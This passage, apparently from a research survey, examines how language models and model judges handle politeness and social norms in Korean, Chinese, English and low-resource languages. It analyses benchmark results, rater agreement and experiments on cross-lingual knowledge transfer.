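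Read as labels, the raters' averages of 4.4 and 4.5 would mean that hardly anyone had noticed the violation, which makes little sense. More likely, the raters treated 1 to 5 as an ordinary scale from bad to good and rewarded conversations that ended well. Hong and colleagues say the same questions applied to the human raters and the model judge, but the two seem to have answered different ones.

This disagreement barely affects the correlation. In Korean, it reduces the covariance by less than 1%. A better design would use separate questions for whether someone broke the norm, whether anyone tried to repair the breach, and how good the repair was.

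### Checking Korean word endings

Some norms a judge has to assess follow fixed rules. Korean, for example, marks speech level mainly in the ending of a sentence's final verb. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested in-car assistants that had to answer Korean drivers at an assigned level: casual (*hae*), everyday polite (*haeyo*) or formal polite (*hapsyo*).

To get reliable human answers, the researchers first collected 1,908 judgements. They threw out 696 after finding that unclear criteria had caused much of the disagreement, then clarified the guidelines and collected 1,200 more. Three people judged each example independently, and the majority decided the answer.

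Eight candidate judges then assessed whether each reply kept to its assigned level. The table shows how often, on average, they agreed with human raters.

| Speech level | Examples | Judge alone | Judge with ending check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 101 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Everyday polite | 96 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Formal polite | 54 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| All | 251 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The judges often confused the two polite levels. The check splits a reply into sentences and fails the reply if any sentence has an ending that doesn't fit the assigned level. Replies that pass still go to the model judge.

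Some judges contributed little to the scoring of formal speech. People accepted 21 of the 54 formal replies, so a judge that accepted everything would agree with them 39% of the time. Three of the eight judges, including two from Korean companies, scored exactly that. With the check, the same three agreed with people every time. They must have accepted all 54 replies on their own, and the check then caught every mistake.

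The 0.94 figure may be slightly too high, since Jeong and colleagues noticed the problem while calibrating judges against these human answers. The check is also narrow. Some endings occur in both casual and formal speech, so a suitable ending doesn't prove that the whole sentence is at the right level. The researchers also chose the level in advance, whereas a judge of Minsu's apology to the president would have to work out which level the relationship calls for as well as whether he used it.

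Human raters don't always agree with each other either. Jeong and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does. Kappa was 0.95 for casual speech and 0.65 for formal speech, but only 0.33 for whether the assistant asked for clarification when it should have. No judge can closely match human raters on a question like that when they disagree among themselves.

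Korean endings may be an example of a wider weakness. Burkert and colleagues asked models whether sentences in 30 languages were grammatical. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the models' most common mistake was accepting ungrammatical sentences. Linguists chose sentences that models find hard, so the result exaggerates how often a judge would make mistakes on ordinary text. Still, a judge that overlooks errors will tend to score a model too high in the languages the model writes less well.

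Burkert and colleagues avoid the problem when evaluating translation by having a model translate an English text into another language and back, so the judges only have to compare two English texts. This would not work for politeness in Korean, because the honorifics would disappear in the translation back into English.

### Model judges in languages with less text

A reliable judge should give an answer the same verdict in any language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this with five judges and 25 languages. They showed each judge correct answers in several translations and treated its verdicts in each language as if they came from a separate rater. Agreement across languages, measured by Fleiss' kappa, averaged about 0.3. Consistency was especially poor in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor extra multilingual training reliably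 improved it. Judges were also less consistent when they graded answers from 1 to 5 than when they answered yes or no.

A kappa of 0.3 can make a judge look worse than it is. Every answer was correct, so a good judge would mark nearly all of them correct, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of the answers to reading questions, yet its kappa was 0.14. Those figures imply that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. GPT-4o's results on mathematics are more worrying, because it accepted 85% of the answers with a kappa of 0.24, which means that switching languages changed its verdict about one time in five.

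Raw agreement can overstate how consistent judges are. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges appeared to agree well when they gave nearly everything the same label, such as "safe". Agreement between different judges was particularly weak on cultural sensitivity, the criterion in that study closest to social norms.

The five judges that Fu and Liu tested are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent. But *When Languages Disagree* (2026) still reports kappas between 0.20 and 0.55 for its basic judge on six sets of questions. It also warns that a judge can be consistent and still be wrong.

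*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) gives the clearest example of how a model judge's consistency can be a very misleading measure of its accuracy. The judge marked passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities and assigned each passage to a category. The passages it marked were similar across three runs, with an average F1 of 0.78. Compared with human annotations, however, its F1 for exact matches was 0.08 in Hausa and 0.07 in isiXhosa. Giving credit for overlapping passages in the right category raises those scores to 0.46 and 0.41. The task is also hard for people, whose annotations agreed with one another less than the judge's runs did.

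Model judges can also miss differences in tone. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pair of phrases about a young person, "they're still learning" in English and *ni utoto tu* ("it is just childishness") in Swahili. The model judge rated them as similar, while a native speaker found the Swahili harsher. The judge and the speaker agreed on 95% of cases overall, but that figure depends on one person's opinion, and the remaining 5% may include the differences that matter most for politeness.

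No simple correction would fix these scores, because model judges don't all err in the same direction. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's scores with native speakers' scores for lessons in ten African languages. The native speakers mostly gave higher scores, especially for teaching quality and linguistic accuracy. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of how researchers use model judges outside English, reviews 33 papers, including an earlier study that found GPT-4's scores were too high, particularly in languages with less text.

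Of those 33 papers, 23 compared a judge with people or known answers in at least one language, though not always in the languages where the judge was most likely to fail. One built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but checked it against human ratings only in English. Eight papers made no such comparison, and three of those scored text in low-resource languages. Fifteen relied on judges from a single family of models, which is risky because models tend to overrate their own writing. GPT-4o may have some of the same bias towards the NormGenesis dialogues, which GPT-4.1, a closely related model, wrote.

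### Reading a published norm score

These questions help to judge how much a score is worth:

- What does each number on the scale stand for? If 3 is the right answer for some dialogues, a higher average is not better.
- Did people who know the culture check the judge in this language, on this kind of dialogue? A check in English, or on fluency, is not enough.
- How many people rated each dialogue, who were they, and did they know which system had written it?
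- Did the researchers measure agreement on individual dialogues or on averages? Look for a separate figure for each type of dialogue.
- How well would a judge do if it always gave the most common answer?
- Does the judge come from the same company as the model it is scoring?
- Could a simple program check part of the answer, such as a verb ending?

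## How English, Chinese and Korean differ

Korean grammar makes speakers mark politeness in nearly every sentence, so a simple program can check it. Chinese speakers show politeness mostly through how they address the other person, and English speakers through their general choice of words. A model can therefore make mistakes in one of these languages that have no equivalent in the others.

### What each language makes a speaker choose

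Korean verb endings differ between casual and polite speech, even in a sentence like "it's raining" (*biga wa* is casual and *biga wayo* is polite). Three speech levels are in common use, so "I had a really good time yesterday" has three versions.

| Speech level | Korean sentence | Typical listener |
|---|---|---|
| Casual (*hae*) | *eoje jeongmal jeulgeowosseo* | A close friend or relative |
| Everyday polite (*haeyo*) | *eoje jeongmal jeulgeowosseoyo* | A colleague or acquaintance |
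| Formal polite (*hapsyo*) | *eoje jeongmal jeulgeowotseumnida* | A stranger at a first meeting, or someone owed great respect |

Traditional Korean grammar has six speech levels. Koreans now use two of them, *hao* and *hakey*, less and less, according to *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026), which describes training data for a bank's customer service chatbot.

Another marker, *-si-*, shows respect for the person the sentence is about. Someone telling a friend that the company president has arrived might say *sajangnimi osyeosseo*. Here *-si-*, shortened to *sy*, shows respect for the president, while the casual ending is for the friend. To tell a client the same thing, the speaker would keep *-si-* but change the ending and say *sajangnimi osyeotseumnida*. A model has to get both the marker and the ending right, and a program that checks only endings won't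 detect a missing *-si-*.

Chinese verbs don't change in this way, so "it's raining" (*xia yu le*) is said the same way to a friend and a president. Speakers do choose how to address someone. The ordinary word for "you" is *ni*, and the respectful one is *nin*. Speakers can also use a name, a job title or a family term such as *ge*, "older brother", which can be friendly between colleagues. An employee might thank her manager with *xiexie nin, Zhang jingli* ("thank you, Manager Zhang") and a friend with *xie la* ("thanks").

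*VideoNorms* (2025), a test of models that interpret video, gives similar pairs in its Chinese instructions. In a business meeting people say *nin hao* ("hello") or *nin guixing?* ("may I ask your surname?"), while friends say *ni hao* or *chi le ma?* ("have you eaten?"). A Chinese speaker who is unsure of the relationship can often avoid "you", but a Korean speaker can't usually avoid the verb.

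English has one "you" and no polite verb endings, so speakers adjust their tone and wording to suit the listener. "I messed up the figures, sorry" and "I apologise for the error in the figures" admit the same mistake, but the second is more formal. What people say can also depend on the relationship. In the American examples in *VideoNorms*, a colleague praises a presentation, while a friend says "You always know how to make me smile". The friend's compliment is polite, but it would be odd to say it to a manager.

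Models also apply the conventions of one language when writing in another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that act on a user's behalf, cites a finding by Havaldar and colleagues that systems trained mostly on English tend to default to the direct style of English speakers. So a model could use every Korean verb ending correctly and still make a request too bluntly.

### The same situations under three sets of rules

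The table compares subnorms from NormGenesis for three situations.

| | American English | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | Don't bow, even to a superior. Show sincerity through eye contact, tone and wording. | Bowing is uncommon in everyday apologies. Use respectful language and a modest tone. | Apologise to a superior at once, without excuses. |
| Reply to a compliment | Accept it graciously and confidently. | Deflect it with *nali nali* ("where, where?") or *bu gan dang* ("I don't deserve it"). | Deflect it with *ayu, geureon malsseum maseyo* ("oh, please don't say that"). |
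| Request to a superior | Be polite but direct. | Be indirect: *bu zhidao fang bu fangbian mafan nin yixia?* ("I wonder if I could trouble you?") | Be indirect: *butakdeuryeodo doelkkayo?* ("may I ask a favour?") |

The last two rows contrast American directness with Chinese and Korean modesty. The apology row is less useful because its rules cover different aspects of apologizing. An American manager may not want a bow, but probably doesn't want excuses either. NormGenesis also has a Chinese subnorm against making excuses to a superior, which is almost the same as the Korean one.

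The mismatch arises because Hong and colleagues started with the Korean rules. They asked a language model for rules specific to Korea rather than universal ones. The model worked from survey answers that don't cover how to word an apology, so it had to supply the wording rules itself. The Chinese and American rules then had to match the Korean ones "in meaning and function" while reflecting local culture.

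Like the American rule about bowing, the American rule about thanking someone is an odd result. The Korean rule is to mention both the person's position and what they did, and the American counterpart is that thanks to a superior usually don't mention rank. If the procedure had started with American rules, Koreans might have been asked about eye contact instead.

Some Chinese dialogues also contradict the Chinese rules. In one, Li Ming arrives late and apologises to his manager. The first draft states that he didn't bow. The revised version adds a slight bow, although bowing is uncommon in everyday apologies according to the rule in the table. The gesture is possible, since *VideoNorms* lists a slight bow among the options for formal Chinese greetings and thanks, but it may have come from the Korean material or from a general idea that East Asians bow.

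### Typical mistakes in Korean and Chinese

Hong and colleagues give examples of mistakes that models make in Korean and Chinese before any revision. They don't report how often each kind occurs, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

In Korean, the level of speech can change between sentences. Minsu arrives late to meet friends at a café and says *jeongmal mianhaeyo* ("I'm really sorry"), which has a polite ending. He then uses the casual ending *-haesseo* to say that he got the time wrong. Either level could be right for some groups, but switching for no reason sounds as if he has forgotten who he is talking to.

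Models also repeat gestures. In another Korean passage, Taehun tells his father that he has failed a job interview. Each of the three times he speaks, the narrator writes that he "lowered his head and said". Used once, the gesture would show shame, but by the third time it seems like a stock gesture that the model uses for any sad son.

The Chinese examples show three other faults:

- Piled-up intensifiers: a son tells his mother he is "really really very very" sorry (*zhende zhende feichang feichang*) and that he feels "especially especially" bad. The repetition makes him sound less sincere.
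- Inconsistent address: an employee offers to clean the coffee machine for his director. He calls him "Brother Lin", uses the respectful *nin* twice, then tells him to rest with the ordinary *ni*. Some speakers do combine "brother" with *nin*, so the switch to *ni* is the clearer mistake.
- Classical phrases beside slang: a student explains late homework to his teacher in literary Chinese, then adds *buhaoyisi ha*, a casual "sorry". In English, it would be like writing "the tardiness was verily mine own oversight, um, my bad".

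The English translations printed with these examples hide some of the faults in the original dialogues, so someone who checked only the English would miss them. Taehun's repeated gesture becomes a "trembling voice". In the café scene, a friend tells Minsu in Korean that he must have had a hard time waiting, which makes no sense because Minsu was the one who was late. The translation removes this mistake by changing "waiting" to "rushing over". It also gives Xiao Lin, the son in the Chinese example, the Japanese surname Kobayashi.

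Hong and colleagues describe the English drafts as generally fluent and don't list common English mistakes. English has no speech levels to mix, but a model can still sound too formal or insincere, and those faults are harder to identify because no single word is wrong.

### How the characters make amends

In NormGenesis dialogues where someone repairs a violation, that person almost always apologises and usually explains themselves. The table shows how many dialogues include each step and which order is most common.

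| | English | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 98.7% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| Explanation | 91.1% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Empathy | 90.6% | 62.0% | 89.2% |
| Compensation | 82.8% | 79.3% | 72.4% |
| Humour | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.0% |
| Most common order | Explanation, apology, compensation | Apology, explanation, compensation | Empathy, apology, explanation |
| Share with that order | 33% | 29% | 32% |

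One Korean dialogue shows how a speaker can start with empathy. Jihun has embarrassed himself in front of a friend, Seoyeon. He first asks whether she was taken aback, then admits he was worried that he had spoiled the mood, but he never says sorry. She taps his shoulder and tells him it has happened to her too.

Hong and colleagues see culturally meaningful differences in these orders. But the paper gives only the most common order in each language, and about two-thirds of the dialogues in each language follow a different one. The most common order in Chinese could be the second most common in English, only a percentage point or two behind the first.

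The order can also depend on what counts as the apology. In a Chinese dialogue, Zhang Qiang arrives late to a meeting, says sorry and blames the traffic and the rain. After his director rebukes him, he accepts responsibility and offers to write up the minutes. Counting from his first "sorry", the order is apology, explanation, compensation, which is common in Chinese. But the turn-by-turn labels mark his opening as an excuse, which makes the order explanation, apology, compensation, as is common in English. The labels have no category for compensation or humour, so the published percentages must come from a separate count, and the paper doesn't give the rules for that count.

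It is also unclear whether the count includes empathy shown by the offended person. In the dialogue about wrong sales figures, the only turn labelled as empathy comes from the president, who is the offended person. If the count includes such turns, it measures forgiveness as well as repair.

The shortage of empathy in Chinese is the largest difference in the table. With 1,200 dialogues per language, random variation between dialogues is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 30 points. Length doesn't explain it either, because the Korean dialogues are shorter on average than the Chinese ones. The gap might reflect a real difference in how Chinese speakers make amends. It might also be left over from the drafting process. Hong and colleagues list missing empathy as a fault in Chinese drafts and call empathy crucial in professional settings, so the figure may be only 62% because revision didn't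 fully fix the fault.

GPT-4.1 wrote all the dialogues from these rules, so the percentages measure how one model portrays the three cultures. Learning about the cultures themselves requires evidence from people.

### What studies of people have found

Human studies don't support a simple ranking of who apologises most. *Culture, Positive and Negative Face Threats, and Apology Intentions* (Guan and Park, 2009) asked Chinese and American students about offences that threaten two kinds of "face". A public insult threatens positive face, the wish to be liked and respected. Wasting someone's afternoon threatens negative face, the wish to be left free to act. The Americans had stronger intentions to apologise for threats to negative face, and the Chinese for threats to positive face.

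Students in that study were also more willing to apologise to a stranger than to a friend. A single percentage for "apology" in each language averages over all these situations. Americans would look more apologetic than the Chinese if a dataset had more cases of wasting someone's afternoon than of insulting them, and less apologetic if it had more insults.

*Cross-cultural differences in apology* (2009) compared American, Chinese and Korean participants, who said whether they would apologise to a stranger and what they thought most people in their own culture would do. The gap between the two answers was larger for Americans and Koreans than for Chinese participants. This is a reason not to treat China and Korea as one East Asian pattern.

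The evidence on requests is clearer. When asking a favour, Koreans tend to apologise and Americans tend to say thank you. Lee and Park (2011) try to explain this difference in *Why Koreans Are More Likely to Favor "Apology," While Americans Are More Likely to Favor "Thank You"*. They argue that both responses are reasonable, because a speaker who thinks about the benefit to herself will give thanks, while one who thinks about the burden on the other person will apologise.

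A Korean employee might therefore open a request with *joesonghajiman* ("I'm sorry, but"), while an American might end one with "thanks in advance". The NormGenesis rules in the earlier table capture the contrast between indirect and direct requests but include neither of these habits. The table shows only one of the ten rules for each language, so the others may cover them.

*I am sorry to send you SPAM* (Park, Lee and Song, 2005) found that a larger share of unsolicited advertising emails contained an apology in Korea than in the United States. This evidence is useful because it records what senders wrote, not what people said they would do. The apologies didn't necessarily make the advertisements more effective, so a model that learned to apologise from Korean marketing emails might learn a convention that does little to help its user.

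In another row of the NormGenesis table, Korean characters offer compensation least often. Real Korean companies, however, promise corrective action more often than American ones when they apologise in public. This doesn't refute the figure, since a company facing angry customers isn't the same as an employee facing his boss, but it is a reason not to conclude that Koreans care less about putting things right.

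Most of these studies are small or limited to students, and some are about twenty years old. *Honor Culture, Image Concerns, and Apologies* notes that research on reluctance to apologise has concentrated on Western settings. The studies above measured whether people would apologise, not the order of the steps, so the three sequences in NormGenesis remain untested. Researchers could test them by giving American, Chinese and Korean participants the same situations, asking what they would say, and coding the answers without knowing what the model had written.

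### Do locally built models do better?

Korean and Chinese companies build models partly on the promise that these models will understand local users better. The best evidence that they do is about knowledge of local society, and much of it comes from a company testing its own model. Locally built models are not consistently better than other models at politeness or social judgement.

*KITE* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could follow 100 instructions that depend on features of Korean. A quarter of the instructions concern honorifics, such as rewriting a polite sentence in casual speech. The others ask for acrostic poems, sentences without certain grammatical particles, and conversions between Korea's two number systems. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o followed 61% of the instructions' separate requirements, while three models built for Korean followed 33%,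 46% and 49%.

GPT-4o was probably much larger than some of these models, so size may explain part of its lead. But two small American models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, scored 52% and 49%, no worse than the best Korean model. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The overall score is also weak evidence of how well a model handles manners. Changing a sentence to casual speech on request tests grammar, but a model writing to someone's mother-in-law has to decide which speech level to use.

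In *Making Sense of Korean Sentences*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked at other meanings that verb endings carry, such as a guess, a promise or a command. Eleven models with up to 10.7 billion parameters had to choose the most natural use of an ending from four options. Their average scores ranged from 13% to 19% for endings that make statements and from 9% to 12% for the other group, which includes commands. A version of Llama 3 adapted to Korean scored 19% on statements, while the original scored 16%.

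Those scores are strangely low, since random guessing among four options would give 25% if each question had one right answer. The scoring or question format may have contributed. The answer key is also uncertain, because a GPT-4 model wrote most of it and Korean speakers often disagreed about the endings they checked. Their agreement on how the endings are used was as low as 0.30 (Krippendorff's alpha) for sentences from academic summaries. The results are a poor guide to how well these models would talk to a Korean user.

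Mi:dm 2.0, a newer Korean model, did much better than its rivals on tests of local knowledge. The telecoms company KT, which made the model, ran the tests and reports them in *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026). The table compares the 11.5-billion-parameter version with Qwen3-14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and EXAONE 3.5, a smaller Korean model from LG.

| Test | Mi:dm 2.0 | Qwen3-14B | EXAONE 3.5 |
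|---|---|---|---|
| K-Pragmatics: honorifics, vocabulary, proverbs and idioms | 86.5 | 86.7 | 73.5 |
| K-Referential: reasoning about Korean society and culture | 89.6 | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| HAERAE: Korean society and culture | 81.5 | 68.4 | 72.9 |

KT wrote the first two tests, which could favour its own model, Mi:dm. But Mi:dm also leads Qwen by 13 points on HAERAE, which other researchers built, so its advantage in cultural knowledge doesn't depend entirely on KT's questions.

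Of the three tests, K-Pragmatics comes closest to measuring politeness. Qwen, the Chinese model, did as well on it as Mi:dm and far better than EXAONE. Qwen also led by 74.0 to 70.8 on what is probably a harder version, though KT's table gives that column another test's name. K-Pragmatics mixes honorifics with proverbs and vocabulary, so a model could score well overall and still be weak at honorifics. Even so, KT's results give little evidence that building a model in Korea improves its command of politeness as much as its knowledge of Korean society.

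The first of two Chinese tests seems to favour local models. In *The Mask of Civility*, Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026) asked six models to sort 100 short conversations into polite, impolite and mock-polite. In one mock-polite example, friends at a barbecue restaurant tell a latecomer what an honour it is that such a busy man has graced them with his presence. They are using respectful words to insult him, so counting polite expressions would give the wrong answer.

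With only basic instructions, DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao each got 86% right and GPT-5.1 got 81%. The researchers, from universities in China and Singapore, conclude that Chinese models did better than American ones. But GPT-5.1 was the only American model, and it beat both of Alibaba's Qwen models, which scored 72% and 78%. DeepSeek and Doubao led GPT-5.1 by five conversations out of 100, which could easily be chance. When the prompt included definitions and examples, GPT-5.1 scored 84% and the Chinese models scored between 83% and 88%.

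The larger test doesn't show a home advantage. *APRiL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,196 Chinese social situations, covering hints, power, norms, conflict, fairness and support. In one, a professor hasn't answered an applicant's emails. The professor may be busy, but a long silence can also be an indirect refusal, in which case advising the applicant to keep writing would make things worse. Models analyse each situation and, in a separate task, write a suitable reply. Each score is out of 100, with points deducted for mistakes such as inventing someone's motives.

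| Model | Built in | Analysis | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | China | 83.6 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | United States | 82.6 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 77.0 | 42.2 |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | China | 74.9 | 41.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | United States | 74.5 | 42.9 |
| Ministral 14B | France | 79.2 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, without reasoning | China | 53.5 | 10.4 |

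DeepSeek narrowly gave the best analyses, but an American model wrote the best replies. The French model beat the Chinese one at both tasks in the comparison of the two models with 14 billion parameters.

The scoring guides for replies have nearly twice as many possible deductions per available point as those for analysis, so a model that makes mistakes at the same rate in both will lose more marks on replies. The low reply scores therefore don't mean that models lose half their social understanding when they have to act on it.

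The order of the leading models also depends on a rule that deducts a point when a reply is longer than the whole scene it responds to. Based on the published rates, GPT-5.1 would have scored about 47 without this rule and finished first, ahead of both Gemini models. The rule is defensible, since few people want a reply longer than the conversation before it. OpenAI's models may also have had a small advantage, because GPT-5.5 wrote the situations from human outlines and GPT-5.6 Luna scored the answers.

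## Finding out why a language lags

Models make mistakes in Chinese and Korean even though both languages have plenty of digital text. Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and Benin, has very little. CulturaX, a cleaned collection of web text, contains about 2.8 trillion tokens of English, 9.5 billion of Bengali, 31 million of Swahili and 43,000 of Yoruba, based on figures in *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads, so all the Yoruba in the collection would fit in a slim paperback.

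A model may have learned less about Nigeria than about France, and so answer questions about Nigeria less accurately even in English. Or it may answer a question about Nigeria correctly in English but wrongly in Yoruba. A single score for "Yoruba" can combine these two problems, which need different remedies.

### The gap in numbers

*AfriNORM* (Gali, Belay and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 65 questions about Yoruba norms, in English and in Yoruba. In one question, Ade is sitting when an elder walks in without greeting him. The right answer is that Ade must greet the elder at once, because the junior person always greets first. One wrong answer reflects general good sense and says Ade may wait, since greetings go both ways. The other is an invented rule that he may not speak until the elder acknowledges him.

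Two other projects allow the same comparison. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet et al., 2026) introduces 296 questions about Igbo customs, proverbs and etiquette. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung et al., 2026) extends BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge such as when people eat dinner, to 33 language-culture pairs. BLEnD is mostly about habits rather than norms, but local people supplied the answers.

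| Subject | Model | In English | In the local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba norms | GPT-5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| Yoruba norms | Llama 3.1 8B | 85.9% | 52.3% |
| Igbo culture | AfriqueQwen 14B | 99.5% | 74.4% |
| Igbo culture | Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 46.1% |
| Daily life in Ireland (Irish) | GPT-4.1 | 60.0% | 41.0% |
| Daily life in Morocco (Arabic) | GPT-4.1 | 43.4% | 31.2% |
| Daily life in Sri Lanka (Tamil) | GPT-4.1 | 47.4% | 38.6% |
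| Daily life in the Philippines (Tagalog) | GPT-4.1 | 61.2% | 64.4% |
| Daily life in Egypt (Arabic) | GPT-4.1 | 58.2% | 64.6% |

Chance could partly explain GPT-5's gap in Yoruba, which is six questions out of 65, but not the larger gaps. Scores were slightly higher in Tagalog and Egyptian Arabic than in English, so asking in the local language doesn't always lower the score.

BLEnD also has questions about Singapore in four languages. GPT-4.1 scored 85% in English, 81% in Mandarin, 77% in Malay and 65% in Tamil. The 20-point gap between English and Tamil is smaller than the gap between countries. In English, the model scored 38 points lower on Sri Lanka than on Singapore. Switching from English to Tamil lowered its Sri Lanka score by only another nine points, so the main problem there seems to be knowledge of the country. The comparison is rough because a separate group of speakers supplied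 each set of answers, and Tamil and Malay Singaporeans may have different customs.

Persian shows a large gap in the opposite direction, with some models doing much better in Persian than in English. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested models on *taarof*, an Iranian form of ritual politeness. When a taxi driver says "Be my guest this time", for example, the passenger should insist on paying. In situations that called for taarof, five models replied suitably 34% to 42% of the time in English. People with no Iranian background scored 42% and native speakers 82%, though each group had only 11 people. In Persian, DeepSeek V3 rose from 37% to 69% and GPT-4o gained 33 percentage points, while Llama 3 gained 13.

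Some norms have no English equivalent to compare with. Bangla has three words for "you": *apni* for elders and strangers, *tumi* for familiar people, and *tui* for close friends and children. *BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could choose suitable pronouns, kinship terms and titles. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 81% right, and the worst, Llama 3 8B, got 46%. Guessing would give about 35%. The models were often too formal, especially when an older person was speaking to a younger one.

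### Too little text, or the wrong kind

A model trained on little text in a language may fail to understand the question or write a usable answer. The four small models that Resck and colleagues tested gave valid answers 97% of the time in English but 35% in Yoruba. In Igbo, Llama 3.1 8B often repeated itself endlessly, and its written explanations scored an average of 0.15 out of 8, compared with 2.98 in English. Researchers can check for this problem by asking easy questions in the same language that are unrelated to culture. If the model fails those too, its score on norms is weak evidence of how much it has learned about the society.

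Uzor and colleagues argue that the knowledge is usually missing in English too. They asked the models to explain their answers to 59 of the questions. GPT-4o mini had chosen the right option 87% of the time, but only 2% of its explanations were fully correct. For six of the eight models, switching from English to Igbo did not reliably make the explanations less accurate, though it often made them less fluent.

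This evidence is weaker than it looks. Scores close to zero in English cannot fall much further in Igbo. A single linguist rated all the explanations and judged 93% of the English ones to be mainly fabrications, but a second rater might have been more generous. The multiple-choice questions, meanwhile, may have been too easy. For a proverb about sharing with the extended family first, one wrong option recommended strictly equal portions to promote "absolute egalitarianism". The models' actual knowledge probably lies between the two scores.

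Training a model on more text in a language does not always help. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Dorna2, a version of it trained further on Persian. The models had to judge whether behaviour fitted Iranian customs. Dorna2 accepted 91% of the suitable behaviour, compared with 63% for Llama, but rejected only 30% of the violations, compared with 73% for Llama. The average of the two rates was 60.5% for Dorna2 and 68% for Llama. The extra training therefore mainly made the model more likely to accept behaviour of either kind, and may have slightly weakened its judgement.

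The kind of text a model learns from matters too. For *LoraxBench*, Aji and Cohn (2025) had professionals translate the same Indonesian questions into 19 local languages, three of them in both a casual and a formal register. In Javanese, "I" is *aku* to a friend and *kula* to a boss. Models had more trouble with Krama, the polite form of Javanese. Javanese has about 91 million speakers, but they seldom use Krama on social media, and casual posts will not teach a model how to address someone formally.

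### Knowledge that stays in one language

English documents that mention the Yoruba rule about greeting elders may help a model answer questions about it in Yoruba. To measure how much they help, researchers would have to count every mention of the rule in both languages, which is impractical in trillions of words. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* by inventing facts and planting them in the training text.

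They made up 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and divided them into 16 groups, one for each combination of how many documents would mention each fact in English (0, 20, 100 or 1,000) and how many in Arabic. They then trained models from scratch on equal amounts of English and Arabic, with these documents mixed in, and tested them on multiple-choice questions in both languages.

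To compare the value of the two languages, they fitted this equation to the results:

accuracy in Arabic = a + b × (Arabic exposures) + c × (English exposures)

Here *b* is the accuracy gained from each exposure in Arabic, and *c* is the accuracy gained from each exposure in English. Dividing *c* by *b* gives the value of a foreign exposure as a share of a native one. A result of 100% would mean the language of the document makes no difference, and 0% would mean foreign documents are useless. The researchers did the same for accuracy in English and averaged the two results.

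For a model with 360 million parameters, a foreign exposure was worth 0.9% of a native one, so a thousand foreign exposures were worth 9 native ones. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%, so a thousand were still worth only 59. These averages assume a linear relationship, although a model learns less from each successive exposure.

English and Arabic differ in script, grammar and vocabulary, and any of these differences might have blocked the transfer. To remove them all at once, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English. A model receives each token as a number, and they gave every token in the second copy a new number, so "bicycle" might be 500 in one copy and 66,036 in the other. The grammar and meanings were identical, but what the model learned from one copy did not help it with the other. The measured transfer was −2.6%, effectively zero, and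 a 7-billion-parameter model did no better.

A model gives each token an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts to capture how the token is used. When the researchers linked the copies by making matching tokens share half of their embeddings, a foreign exposure became worth 82.7% of a native one. Sharing a fifth helped much less. They also tried starting matching tokens with identical embeddings and letting training change them. This gave 78.6%, so training had made the embeddings in some pairs different.

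| Training text | Value of a foreign exposure | Native exposures that 1,000 foreign ones equal |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 0.9% | 9 |
| English and Arabic, 7-billion-parameter model | 5.9% | 59 |
| English and Russian | 1.9% | 19 |
| Two copies of English, no shared tokens | −2.6% | 0 |
| Two copies of English, 20% of each embedding tied | 8.6% | 86 |
| Two copies of English, 50% of each embedding tied | 82.7% | 827 |
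| English and Arabic translated word by word | 12.6% | 126 |

The last row shows a way to apply this to real languages. A program replaces each Arabic word with an English one from a dictionary but keeps the Arabic word order, so a sentence might begin "failed the languages the disjoint". The program can reverse the process, so users can read and write ordinary Arabic. This method raised the value of a foreign exposure from 0.9% to 12.6% for Arabic and from 1.9% to 23.3% for Russian.

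Sharing an alphabet was not enough. When the researchers only spelled Arabic words in Latin letters, the value was −0.3%, and when they shuffled the dictionary so that words no longer matched in meaning, it was 3.0%. The benefit also depended on the direction of transfer. Arabic exposures were worth 17.9% when the questions were in English, but English exposures were worth only 7.3% when the questions were in Arabic. A low-resource language would mostly need transfer from English, which was the weaker direction here.

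### How far the planted facts explain the lag

Facts about a bicycle company are much simpler than norms, which depend on the situation and often on wording. The models were also far smaller than today's best, had no fine-tuning and trained on equal amounts of text in only two languages. GPT-5 answered 89% of the Yoruba questions even though Yoruba text is scarce, so a large model must be able to use some of what it learned in other languages. It may, for example, work out the answer in English first.

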